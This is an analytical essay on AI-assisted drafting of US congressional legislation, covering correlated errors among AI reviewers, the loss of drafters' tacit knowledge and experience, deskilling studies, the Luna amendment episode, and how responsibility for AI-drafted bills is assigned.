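These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often congressional staff notice flaws in bills. If five readers each independently have a 20 percent chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that all five miss it is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent, so together they catch it 67 percent of the time. If Congress replaced them with one AI reader that catches 60 percent of flaws, more flaws would get through, even though the AI catches three times as many as any one of the people. An AI reader that catches 90 percent would be an improvement.

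But using AI doesn't require dismissing the people. Together, the five readers and the AI that catches 90 percent of flaws would catch about 97 percent, so dismissing the readers would triple the share of flaws missed, from about 3 percent to 10 percent. Keeping even one of the original readers alongside the AI that catches 60 percent would raise the total to 68 percent, slightly more than the five readers caught on their own.

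These calculations overstate how well human readers catch mistakes, because real staff are not independent of each other. If all five work from the same section-by-section summary, they will all miss whatever it leaves out. Some flaws are also hard for anyone to spot. And many people may sign off on a bill when only an attorney and a committee aide have read its actual wording.

### When AI reviewers miss the same flaws

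An obvious way to make up for losing people is to add more AI reviewers, perhaps from different companies. If each caught 60 percent of flaws, independently of the others, two would catch 84 percent and three would catch 94 percent.

Now suppose that each AI reviewer still catches 60 percent of flaws overall, but that 30 percent of flaws are of a kind no current model can detect. Two AI reviewers would catch 69 percent and three would catch 70, and adding more would never raise the total above 70. Adding a person who catches only a fifth of the flaws of every kind would raise the three reviewers' total to 76 percent. These numbers are all hypothetical, but recent research suggests that language models share many of their errors.

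In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had been guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them.

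The same researchers simulated a job market, in which an applicant overlooked by every employer is like a flaw missed by every reviewer of a bill. Each of 20 employers interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If the employers' choices were unrelated, 0.75^20 of the applicants, or about 0.3 percent, would get no interviews. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the difference may not all be error, but adding employers helped much less than it would have if their choices were unrelated.

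Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. The models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time on one set of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Three judges with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, according to a standard formula that divides the number of judges, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1) times the correlation.

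People's errors seem to overlap less than models' errors do. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and found that by the same formula they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Simulated panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 across three sets of questions. The comparison somewhat favours the people, since Kohli counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also reports high overlap among models, with an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters, though that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

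None of these experiments used bills, and most measured how well models vote. Reviewing a bill is different because one good objection can be enough. By that standard, extra AI reviewers look more useful. At least one of Kohli's nine models was right on 949 of the 1,000 questions, compared with about 675 for the average model. Some of that is luck, since there were only three possible answers, and somebody would still have to work out which objection was correct. More worryingly, all nine models got the other 51 questions wrong, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

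Mixing different kinds of reviewer helps more than adding similar ones. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller and much less accurate models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The three best models still voted slightly more accurately than this mixed panel, so a more independent panel isn't always more accurate. But a weak reviewer who makes different mistakes can be worth having, which is also a reason to keep a person who catches only a fifth of the flaws.

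A reviewer that resembles the drafter may also miss the drafter's mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge tends to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself, particularly when they come from models made by the same company. An aide who drafts with one chatbot and checks the result with another may therefore get a less independent review than it seems. If both models assume that "State" means the 50 states, the second won't flag that assumption.

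### Better models and human mistakes

People often confuse two objections to AI drafting. The first is that AI drafts badly. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute told Politico in August 2026 that AI is "not capable of drafting legislation that you would want to enact into law". That may be true of the general chatbots that aides have mostly been using. But better models and lookup tools like the one Bansal and colleagues tested weaken this objection, so it would be unwise to rest the case for human drafters on it.

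The other objection is that fewer independent readers check the text. Better models may not help with this and could make it worse if offices rely on a few very accurate models that share their remaining errors. Greater accuracy does make losing human readers matter less. If an AI reader caught 99 percent of flaws, dismissing five people who each catch 20 percent would let through fewer than one more flaw in every hundred. But the remaining flaws would tend to be the same everywhere. If a popular model misinterpreted "State," the error could appear in hundreds of bills across Congress and the state legislatures, rather than only in the bills one drafter works on. Such an error might be easier to correct, but only once somebody noticed it.

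Human drafters also let errors through, as defenders of AI drafting point out. In the 2017 tax act, Congress meant to let shops and restaurants write off renovations over 15 years, but the text left those renovations off the relevant list, so a 39-year period applied until Congress corrected it in 2020. Long before chatbots, congressional staff were making mistakes over the distinctions that worry Ballou, according to TaxProf Blog. Many of the counsel's attorneys who check the drafts are also fairly new. The Next Web reports that 58 percent of the attorneys have served for less than a decade.

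This is a good answer to the complaint that AI drafts badly, because the fair comparison is with the drafters Congress actually has, but it doesn't address the worry about independence. Bills have several readers because people make mistakes, and the 2017 error got past all of them.

The reply does, however, strengthen the case for using AI alongside people. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested AI agents that look for bad citations in legal briefs. When the researchers examined what seemed to be false alarms, they found 17 real mistakes in the original briefs that the lawyers who filed them had missed, including misspelt case names, wrong page numbers and a misquotation.

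Congress could test how much AI and its lawyers complement each other by planting known flaws in old bills, having the lawyers and several AI models review them separately, and recording which flaws each one missed. If the lawyers and the models missed mostly different flaws, Congress would have a strong case for paying for both. If the lawyers caught nothing that the models had missed, the case for keeping human readers would have to rest on their other work.

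## What drafters know and how they learn it

Much of that other work depends on things drafters know that appear nowhere in the bill. AI drafting is a bigger threat to how aides and junior attorneys acquire this knowledge than to attorneys who already have it, who lose nothing directly. Aides and junior attorneys learn a subject largely by working out how to put it into law. But Congress was losing such knowledge decades before chatbots, so AI can explain only part of the loss.

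### What the text leaves out

The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of know-how tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers into the fall, along a curve whose sharpness depends on the angle of tilt and the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist could state this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright.

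Some drafting knowledge is hard to put into words. For *Constituencies and Control in Statutory Drafting*, Oei and Osofsky (2019) interviewed 26 people, nearly all lawyers, who had worked on tax legislation for the government. Several said that tax law had a certain style, but some of them had trouble describing it when pressed. A few outlined it as a general rule followed by exceptions, then definitions, then effective dates.

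Other knowledge is tacit only in the looser sense that nobody has written it down. An attorney might be able to explain in a minute why a clause is worded oddly, if somebody asks and the attorney still works at the drafting office.

Odd wording often results from years of additions. Oei and Osofsky's interviewees said that drafters change as little of an old rule as they can, because court rulings, regulations and other sections already rely on its words. Instead, they add a new provision, sometimes far from the old rule and without an obvious cross-reference. One interviewee warned that tidying the result, as a newcomer may want to do, meant "disturbing a whole lot of things that may never get to court", since millions of taxpayers and accountants had settled on a reading. The interviews covered only tax, but the same habit could explain how Medicare's payment formula came to depend on a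 distant multiplier.

Drafters also need to know how an agency will apply a phrase. The same interviewee thought the wording on the tax authority's forms mattered more than anything a court might decide. In the rural doctors' bill, the map that Medicare officials use to decide what counts as rural could matter as much as the new rate. Agencies supply some of this knowledge when they help with drafts. In *Legislating in the Shadows*, Walker (2017) concludes from interviews and surveys at agencies that their help keeps Congress from disrupting existing law unnecessarily, but also gives them an active role that outsiders can't easily see. This source has shrunk in tax, where a division of the Internal Revenue Service that routinely commented on draft bills no longer exists.

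Some vague wording in bills protects a compromise. Suppose the rural doctors' bill covers doctors who practise "primarily" in rural areas, because two committee members could not agree on a number of days. An attorney who attended the negotiations would leave the word alone. A chatbot asked to make the bill clearer might change it to "more than half of all working days", which is easier to apply but reopens the argument. Oei and Osofsky heard that legislators can often agree on a small change when a clearer rewrite would need much wider support. Some members were so suspicious of rewriting that they might block a bill that only corrected technical errors.

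### Ward Hussey's drafting room

The best account of how drafters once shared this knowledge comes from tax law. Ward Hussey joined the House counsel's office in 1946 and stayed for 43 years. In his time the tax committees agreed on concepts, and the statutory language came later. After a markup, the tax staff gathered around a large table.

Hussey then asked them how they thought Congress's aims should become law, why they preferred one rule to another, and what problems the preferred rule would cause. The staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation supplied most of the answers. Hussey and his deputy, John Buckley, wrote the text only after this questioning was over. People who had worked with Hussey told Oei and Osofsky that he could tell how a change in one part of the tax code would affect the others. They also said that nobody brought him alternative wording, and one recalled him throwing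 people out of the room.

This order of work forced the staff to understand a policy before any text existed. Anyone who had spent an afternoon answering Hussey's questions about a rule could presumably explain it to a member.

In the mid-1990s Bill Archer, who chaired the House's tax-writing committee, began requiring actual statutory language for markups. According to the interviewees, members still didn't read the language, but staff had to make more decisions about wording before members had given them any guidance. The extra work also led staff to seek more drafting help from lobbyists. An aide who took a lobbyist's draft in 1998 missed much of what drafting teaches, as does an aide who takes a chatbot's draft today, although the lobbyist at least knew the industry and could answer questions about it.

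There are reasons not to be too nostalgic about Hussey. The people who praised him were remembering events from about thirty years earlier. Oei and Osofsky found many of their interviewees through other interviewees, who may have shared their opinions, and the House counsel's office declined to take part. One interviewee said that the usual process "basically fell apart" when Congress rushed through a gigantic bill at the end of a session. The experts also produced a tax code that few outsiders could follow, though most interviewees did not consider this a problem. Drafters who all know how the code fits together have little reason to make the text explain it, so Congress depends on those drafters staying.

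### Staff who stayed for decades

Legislative drafters used to stay in their jobs for a very long time. *Crafting Structural Tax Legislation in a Highly Polarized Congress* (Yin, 2018) describes almost fifty years, ending in the mid-1970s, when the staffs of the Treasury and the Joint Committee on Taxation, both known for nonpartisan expertise, did nearly all the professional work on tax bills. Colin Stam spent 37 years on the joint committee's staff, and Larry Woodworth, who succeeded him as its chief, spent 34.

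The tax committees then built up their own staffs, which at first were mostly nonpartisan in practice. From about 1991, most of the other people working on tax bills were partisan aides to party leaders, committee chairs or individual members. An individual member's aide usually handles all of that member's tax work alone, whereas the joint committee has enough staff to specialise. Committees also cut their staff after the Republicans won Congress in 1994. *Written Testimony of Dr. Beth Simone Noveck*, given to a House subcommittee, says that committee staffs are now roughly 40 percent smaller than in 1980.

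Yin thinks these changes have made "structural" legislation rarer. Such bills repair an intricate set of tax rules without changing the policy behind them. The work takes deep knowledge of how the rules interact and brings a partisan aide's boss little credit, so the aide has good reason to do something else. Yin once ran the joint committee's staff, so he might be expected to value its kind of expertise, and he calls the dates of his periods very approximate. But his account fits what Oei and Osofsky heard from people who had worked in the process at different times.

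The tax staff were also exceptional, and much of Congress never had anyone like Hussey. In 1946 Congress let most committees hire up to four professionals each without regard to party. *Legislative Gridlock and Nonpartisan Staff* (Yin 2013) cites a 1953 estimate that only about half of the committees' professional staff were competent and well trained, and that committees had hired the rest for political reasons.

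### Experience in the counsel's office

The House counsel's office has better numbers. Burke gave Congress these figures in April 2025:

| | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | 47 | 53 | 59 | 68 | 73 |
| Average years of experience | 15.5 | 12.8 | 12.3 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

The biggest fall came between 2018 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Hiring beginners lowers an average, but it can't account for this drop. If all 47 attorneys had stayed for those two years, they would have had about 820 years of combined experience by 2020. The whole office, including the new attorneys, had about 680, so attorneys with at least 140 years of combined experience must have left.

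The later figures are less bleak than the average suggests, because the office's total experience grew. Multiplying the number of attorneys by their average experience gives about 730 years in 2018 and 880 in April 2025. Burke's percentages imply that the number of attorneys with ten or more years of service rose from 28 to 32 over that period, while the number with less than ten rose from 19 to 41. The main change is that the number of attorneys who need teaching has grown much more than the number who can teach them. The office also lost some of its most experienced attorneys, as those with 30 or more years of service fell from 19 percent of the total to 9 percent.

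Burke calls this a "training bottleneck". The attorneys who are experts in an area of law also have to train the newcomers, which is hardest on a team that is already overworked. Four of the 11 attorneys the office was hiring that year had worked there before, so they needed no training and could help train the others.

The share of attorneys with less than ten years of service rose from 40 percent in 2018 to 56 percent in April 2025, but only to 58 percent in Burke's March 2026 testimony. The Next Web also reports from that testimony that average experience has fallen 22 percent since the Congress of 2019–20. Burke's earlier table shows a fall of the same size since 2018. Because the two figures have different starting points, we can't tell from them whether the average has changed since April 2025.

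AI drafts could make this existing bottleneck worse, because experts who spend time repairing a chatbot's drafts have less time to teach new attorneys.

### What an aide learns from drafting

The counsel's attorneys also teach congressional aides. Burke says the office has long shown staff how to understand and explain legislation, so that they can tell members whether a bill does what the members want. The office runs courses, but it does most of this teaching in drafting sessions where attorneys and aides work through a bill together. Burke told Congress that the office's workload left too little time for these sessions. The office saw the value of teaching its clients before ChatGPT appeared. Ballou (2024) lists it alongside people and technology in an April 2022 plan to increase the office's capacity.

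An aide working on the proposal to give rural patients a tax credit of $2,000 a year for travel arrives at the drafting session knowing little more than the amount. When the attorney asks about households that owe no tax, the aide has to go back to the member, and so learns why the credit should be refundable. Weeks later, the aide can explain that choice in a five-minute briefing for the member before a vote.

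A first draft written by a chatbot has no obvious gap for the aide to fill. The attorney may notice that the deduction is wrong, confirm by email that the member wanted a refundable credit, and change it. The bill is now correct, but the aide may not understand why. An aide who asks the attorney only to format the draft doesn't receive that email.

An aide would probably learn even less if the chatbot's draft were flawless, because the attorney would have nothing to ask about. As the drafts improve, aides have to make more of a deliberate effort to learn what they used to pick up by drafting.

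Some people in Congress think aides who draft with AI are already learning less. According to Engadget, Politico reported in August 2026 that these aides no longer have to "learn the issue as deeply" and are less familiar with what their own bills are meant to accomplish. This is an impression, and nobody seems to have tested what aides know about their bills. Some aides may instead use the time they save to study the policy or talk to people such as staff at rural clinics, and end up knowing more.

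### Evidence from other skilled work

Studies of other occupations give some idea of how serious the problem could be. The best-known one, *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025), concerns doctors who already had the skill. It covered four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to spot growths in the bowel. Doctors used the AI in some examinations and worked without it in others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

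Before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. One explanation is that they had come to rely on the software and looked less carefully without it.

But this was an observational study, which did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure. The centres were also much busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies, including those done with AI, compared with 795 before, and tired doctors might miss more. The result gives some reason to worry about House attorneys who spend their days checking AI drafts. It applies poorly to most of what they know, such as why a committee chose the word "primarily", because that depends on memory rather than the sustained attention needed to spot a growth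 on a screen. It also doesn't show how AI would affect new aides, who haven't yet developed the skill that the doctors may have lost.

An experiment with programmers comes closer to the aides' position. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, gave 52 mostly junior programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar code library. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could have been chance.

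How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Programmers who left most of the work to it typically averaged less than 40 percent on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain the code, or asked only about concepts, averaged 65 percent or more. The programmers chose their own approaches, and some of the groups had only two to four people, so the high scorers may have been more eager to learn.

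Like these programmers, an aide who is new to Medicare has to understand an unfamiliar system while a tool is available to do the writing. The experiment may exaggerate the harm to aides, because a quiz taken straight after the task can't measure what somebody would know after three months of work on a bill, including meetings and phone calls. But it may understate the harm in another way, because faulty code often produces an error message and a faulty bill doesn't. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and learned by fixing them. The closest thing an aide gets to an error message is a question from the attorney, and an overworked attorney may find it quicker to correct the draft without asking.

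### Using AI to keep what people know

AI could also preserve some of the knowledge that Congress loses when people leave. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an aide who asked Claude whether he had ever pitched an interview on surveillance law to a television booker, and immediately got the name of a contact. Something similar could work for bills. Burke says the counsel's office has brought its drafts and its emails with clients into one system. A search might show a new attorney that the word "primarily" replaced a specific number of days in the third draft, after an email from a committee aide.

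Some legislatures already have such tools. Noveck reports that Brazil's Ulysses system matches bills with earlier analyses and subject experts, and that the European Parliament's Archibot helps people explore legislative history. Finding experts may be the more useful function, since they can explain things the files don't record.

A language model may even pick up the drafting style that Oei and Osofsky's interviewees struggled to describe, because it learns patterns from thousands of examples without anyone having to state the rule. So the knowledge that people find hardest to put into words may be some of the easiest for AI to acquire. The knowledge it would miss is often simple enough to fit in a sentence, such as a reason given only in conversation, an official's confidential view of how the agency would apply a phrase, or a bargain both sides preferred not to write down.

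More of this could go into the files, but there are obstacles. The House counsel's office declined Oei and Osofsky's interview requests, citing confidentiality, so it presumably would not allow one member's drafts to be searched to answer another member's question. Staff might also write less down if they expected colleagues to search it. And the files can show why drafters chose a word, but not whether the reason still holds. If the two members who argued over "primarily" have since retired, Congress may be free to choose a clearer word, but somebody has to know that the argument is over.

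Alternatively, AI could question aides as Hussey did, which is one way to carry out TaxProf Blog's idea of discussing policy with AI before asking it for a bill. A school experiment gives this some support. In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey who practised mathematics with GPT-4 or with only their usual materials. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice but 17 percent worse in a later exam without it. Another group, whose chatbot gave hints prepared with teachers and withheld the answers, did about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI.

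So a tool that makes people think can avoid most of the harm, though this one did not improve the students' mathematics. The comparison may be more favourable for aides, since few of them would get a long session with an expert anyway. With a tool that prompted them to consider households that owe no tax, they would at least arrive at the counsel's office with an answer.

It would still lack two things that made Hussey's questions work. He could refuse to write anything until he was satisfied, but an aide in a hurry can tell a chatbot to skip the questions and produce the bill. The House could build a tool that withholds the text until its questions are answered. But Hussey also questioned people who knew a great deal about tax and could tell him when a rule would not work. An aide who doesn't know the answer will be tempted to ask the chatbot, and the attorneys best able to check its answer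 are the same ones who have too little time to teach.

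## Who answers for the text

A member is officially responsible for a bill even if their aide never learned why its tax credit should be refundable. AI drafting doesn't change that, but it makes it less likely that anyone in the office can explain the text. Most of the rules that lawmakers have adopted or proposed so far do little about this problem.

### Explanation, sanction and removal

According to The Next Web, Representative Norma Torres said that responsibility for legislation rests with members and their staff and "cannot be outsourced to a chatbot". But people use words like "responsibility" and "accountability" to mean at least three things: that someone can explain what a provision does and why the drafter chose those words, that someone with authority can punish a person for a mistake, or that voters can remove someone from office.

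No one involved in the rural doctors' bill was fully accountable in all three ways:

| | Can explain the provision | Can be punished for a mistake | Can be voted out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aide | Usually the policy | Yes, by the member | No |
| Attorney in the counsel's office | Usually the wording, but only to the client | Yes, by the office | No |
| Member | Often only in outline | Rarely | Yes |

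Part of the member's protection from punishment comes from the Constitution, which bars courts from questioning members about "any Speech or Debate", a phrase that covers introducing bills and voting on them. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court extended this protection to aides who help a member with such work. The House can censure or expel members, but it uses those powers for misconduct, not for careless drafting.

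This arrangement worked, when it did, because the people in it could reach one another. Voters who disliked the payment formula could complain to the member, who could ask the aide, who could call the attorney. The member could also fire an aide who had no answer.

When a chatbot drafts the text instead of an aide, voters can still remove the member, and the member can still fire the aide. But if the aide doesn't know why a clause is worded as it is, firing the aide won't reveal the reason.

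A chatbot will explain a clause to anyone who asks. A reader can check its explanation of what the clause does against the text, but an explanation of why the draft says "State" and not "State or territory" is harder to check. A chatbot in a new conversation may have no record of writing the draft, and could then offer only a plausible reason. The original conversation, if the office kept it, would at least show what the aide asked for.

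### The Luna amendment

The best-known case of AI text in Congress shows that these kinds of accountability can exist without one another. In June 2026 Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill, and her office sent the House Rules Committee a short summary of it. The summary began with a stray phrase about "example specific factors" and a note that something was identical to H.R. 100, a bill from an earlier Congress. These were followed by a time, 11:25 AM, and the words "Claude responded:". The summary then described the amendment, which would make the Secretary of Defense designate the military's work at the southwest border as a named operation.

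A staffer had pasted in part of a conversation with the chatbot, according to *Incident 1641* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The words before the time may have been the end of the staffer's request. If so, the note about H.R. 100 could have been an example for the chatbot to follow. But anyone reading the summary would have taken the note as a fact about Luna's amendment.

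Luna gave several accounts of what had happened. In an early post, quoted in Engadget's *C'mon, you don't need an AI to check your spelling*, she wrote that her staff "used AI to correct a draft text and didn't edit". She deleted her first posts and then wrote that staff had used AI only to check the spelling and grammar of the summary. "NO Legislation is ever drafted with AI," she added, according to The Verge's *Congresswoman denies staff used AI to write defense funding amendment*. But she also told a reporter that she had teased her staff with the words "really? Summarize on Claude", which sounds like more than a spelling check (Griffing, 2026, *House Republican Pressed on Accusations She Used AI*).

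Luna told the same reporter that it was "not legal" to submit legislation written that way. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that neither the law nor House rules forbid staff from using AI to write legislative materials. Luna later said there was "nothing illegal" about her staffer's summary. So the person officially responsible for the amendment was unclear about how her office had produced the summary and what the rules allowed.

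Someone may still have understood the amendment itself. Its main idea is simple, and an attorney in the counsel's office probably drafted the text, since the Rules Committee often refuses floor amendments drafted by anyone else. That attorney could not have explained it to the press. Luna perhaps could have, but in the exchange Griffing published, the reporter asked whether a chatbot had written the text, not what a named operation was or why the border mission needed to be one.

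Luna and her staffer received little blame. Luna faced some mockery and asked her staff to double-check their work, but she told The Washington Post that she was "not gonna knock" the staffer for using Claude. The House had no rule under which to punish anyone.

House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a guide to the floor amendments for the party's members, lists a corrected version of the summary, but that version opens with the same words that followed "Claude responded:" in the screenshots. Whoever corrected the summary removed the evidence that a chatbot had worked on it and kept the chatbot's sentence. There may be nothing wrong with that sentence, but other offices could easily conclude from the episode that they should delete signs of chatbot use, such as the timestamp.

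The House then adopted the amendment by voice vote, in a block with at least 75 others. The rules allowed up to 40 minutes of debate for the whole block, or about half a minute for each amendment. A voice vote leaves no record of how each member voted, so a voter who objected to this amendment could hold only Luna responsible. The House was passing amendments in blocks long before it had chatbots. A member deciding whether to object to an amendment in a block would have had little information except summaries like this one.

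### Responsibility without control

A more serious mistake would be harder to dismiss. Suppose a chatbot defined "State" as the 50 states in the rural doctors' bill, the bill became law, and clinics in Puerto Rico lost money. The member relied on the aide, the aide relied on the chatbot, and the counsel's office only formatted the text. Someone would be blamed for excluding Puerto Rico, even though nobody had decided to.

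The person who answers for an AI-drafted text can be what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the driver, but the human in this role protects the technology's reputation.

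Elish studied how investigators and the press explained well-known accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators did not realise that a valve was stuck open, because an indicator light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the plane, and all 228 people aboard died. The operators did make errors in both cases, but Elish argues that public accounts focused more on those errors than on the designs that had made them likely. A few cases can't show how often this happens.

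Her idea doesn't fit members of Congress very well. The pilots had minutes to understand a failure they had not caused. A member has weeks, chooses whether the office uses chatbots, and can decline to introduce a bill that nobody in the office can explain. It is therefore fairly reasonable to blame the member for a clause that nobody can explain.

It fits junior staff better. A 23-year-old aide whose boss expects three bills a week because chatbots make that possible has little chance to study each one. An attorney who receives a long AI draft the night before a deadline is in much the same position. If the clause about "State" caused trouble, the member could fire the aide and blame the counsel's office. The office could hardly defend itself, because the law requires it to keep its communications with members confidential.

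For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. He compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithmic advice, which shows that people often defer to bad advice and that when they do overrule an algorithm, they often do so in the wrong cases.

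Green concludes that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. He also finds that the policies do harm, because they make faulty algorithms look safe and let agencies and vendors pass responsibility to the staff who use them. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the task and that people can actually oversee it. The public would then be able to review the evidence and reject the plan.

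Much of that research concerned algorithms that score individuals, such as defendants who might reoffend. Reviewing a bill is easier in one way, because several people can read the whole text and may have weeks to do it. But an aide gets even less feedback than a judge. A court may learn within months that a released defendant has committed another crime, while a faulty payment formula could go unnoticed for years, and by then the aide has probably left.

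The House did not follow Green's order. By December 2023 it was already using AI to help draft bills, mainly to correct grammar, refine drafts and summarise, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy & Implementation* (2023). Officials were still working on a formal AI policy. Nobody seems to have published a test that meets Green's standard, which would give aides AI drafts containing choices the member never made and count how many the aides notice.

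### How accountable the staff were

Defenders of AI drafting can reply that voters never had much control over the people who wrote the text. Voters don't elect aides, and few could name one. Legal experts in NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026) pointed out that legislators also adopt lobbyists' bills with few changes. A member who introduces a bill written by a trade association may be no better able to explain it than one who introduces a bill written by a chatbot.

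The counsel's confidentiality strengthens this reply. Federal law requires the office to maintain an attorney-client relationship with the members and committees it serves. If an attorney warned a member that the rural rate would clash with the multiplier and the member went ahead anyway, voters would probably never find out. The attorney's explanation therefore helps the public only if the member passes it on.

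Aides may not even know what the public wants. In 2016, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors, the senior aides in members' offices, for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019). The 101 who responded estimated what share of their constituents supported each of five policies, on gun sales, carbon emissions, health insurance, the minimum wage and infrastructure. The researchers compared these guesses with their own estimates of opinion in each district or state, based on a large national survey.

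The guesses were often far off. The researchers wrote in The New York Times in 2018 that 92 percent of the aides underestimated support for background checks on gun buyers, including every Republican aide and more than 85 percent of the Democrats. The average aide also thought only a minority of constituents wanted carbon emissions regulated, when a majority did.

Aides tended to assume that constituents agreed with them, and those who relied more on conservative and business groups for information had more skewed perceptions of constituents' views. In an experiment within the survey, aides treated letters from businesses as more representative of constituents' views than letters from ordinary constituents. About 45 percent of aides said they had changed their minds about legislation after a group gave money to the member's campaign.

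Fewer than one in ten of the aides the researchers contacted took part, so the sample may not represent senior staff as a whole. The measure of public opinion is also questionable. National polls put support for background checks at around 90 percent, but in November 2016 ballot measures, Maine's voters rejected them and Nevada's approved them by less than one percentage point. Aides who guessed low may have been thinking of how people vote after a campaign rather than how they answer surveys. That might explain some of the gap on guns, but it doesn't explain why aides' guesses followed their own opinions.

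The survey also weakens the argument that human readers make different mistakes from one another. Nearly all these aides erred in the same direction on background checks, so consulting five of them would not have helped much.

It also matters whom aides expect to work for next. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator brought in 24 percent less revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists still knew as much about policy, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection.

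The prospect of a lobbying job may affect aides while they still work in Congress. Shepherd and You (2020) found in *Exit Strategy* that members who employed future lobbyists sponsored more bills on health and commerce, the subjects lobbying clients care about most. Their offices also gave lobbying firms more access during the staffer's last Congress. This is only a correlation, since aides who know health policy well may be both good at producing health bills and attractive to lobbying firms. The law limits such moves modestly, by making highly paid House aides wait a year before they lobby the office or committee that employed them.

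A chatbot has no job prospects that could influence its drafting. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that AI could reduce mistakes and human prejudice in lawmaking, but he also worries that legislators who rely on it too much will stop thinking problems through. Conversations with a chatbot can also leave a written record. If offices published those records, the public would know more about where a clause came from than it has learned from private conversations between aides and lobbyists.

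This is a strong case against treating staff as the public's representatives, but a weaker one for doing without them, because most of the evidence concerns what aides want or believe rather than whether they understand a text. An aide who is wrong about constituents' views on guns and hopes to work for a hospital company may still know exactly what the Medicare clause does. The member can correct for the aide's bias by asking somebody else, but only if the aide can explain the clause.

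Chatbots also bring a conflict of interest because, as The Philadelphia Inquirer points out, Congress regulates the companies that make them. There is no evidence that any company has slanted the bills its model drafts. But a slant in a popular model could affect bills on AI in hundreds of offices at once, while an aide who hopes for a lobbying job affects the bills of one office. Offices are not publishing their conversations with chatbots, and one staffer told Politico that using AI in Congress still felt taboo.

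### Rules that keep a person responsible

Under the House guidance, AI may help write a bill but may not finalise it. The guidance came out of a private 2024 meeting that about 150 chiefs of staff attended. Staff who break the rules could lose access to AI tools, lose their jobs or even go to prison, but catching them depends largely on staff reporting their colleagues or themselves. Nobody The Washington Post asked knew of either chamber formally disciplining anyone. The office of the House's chief administrative officer would not comment on enforcement.

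Better enforcement of the guidance would do little to ensure that anyone understands the text. An aide who changes one comma in a chatbot's draft has arguably finalised it. The guidance ensures that a person handles the text last. Green criticises this kind of rule because nobody has to show that the person can tell a good draft from a bad one.

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has stricter rules for her office. Her staff may use AI to "enhance and streamline" their work but not to generate "final products", such as floor speeches. Slotkin said she did not want "absolute schlock" in her memos. Staff must take training, and the office does unannounced spot checks.

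The spot checks are the most promising part because somebody looks at the work, but how much they achieve depends on what the inspector looks for. Inspectors who look for signs of AI will teach staff to hide them, as the Luna episode may have done. An inspector who picked a memo and asked the aide to explain it without a laptop would find out whether the aide understood it, no matter who or what wrote the first draft. That would also catch an aide who had copied from a lobbyist.

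Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce a state constitutional amendment on December 7, 2026, to prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. A law made in violation of the amendment would be invalid. Krell told NPR that legislators could still use AI for research and analysis, but that "AI is not the 4th branch of government". Two-thirds of each chamber would have to approve the amendment before it went to the voters.

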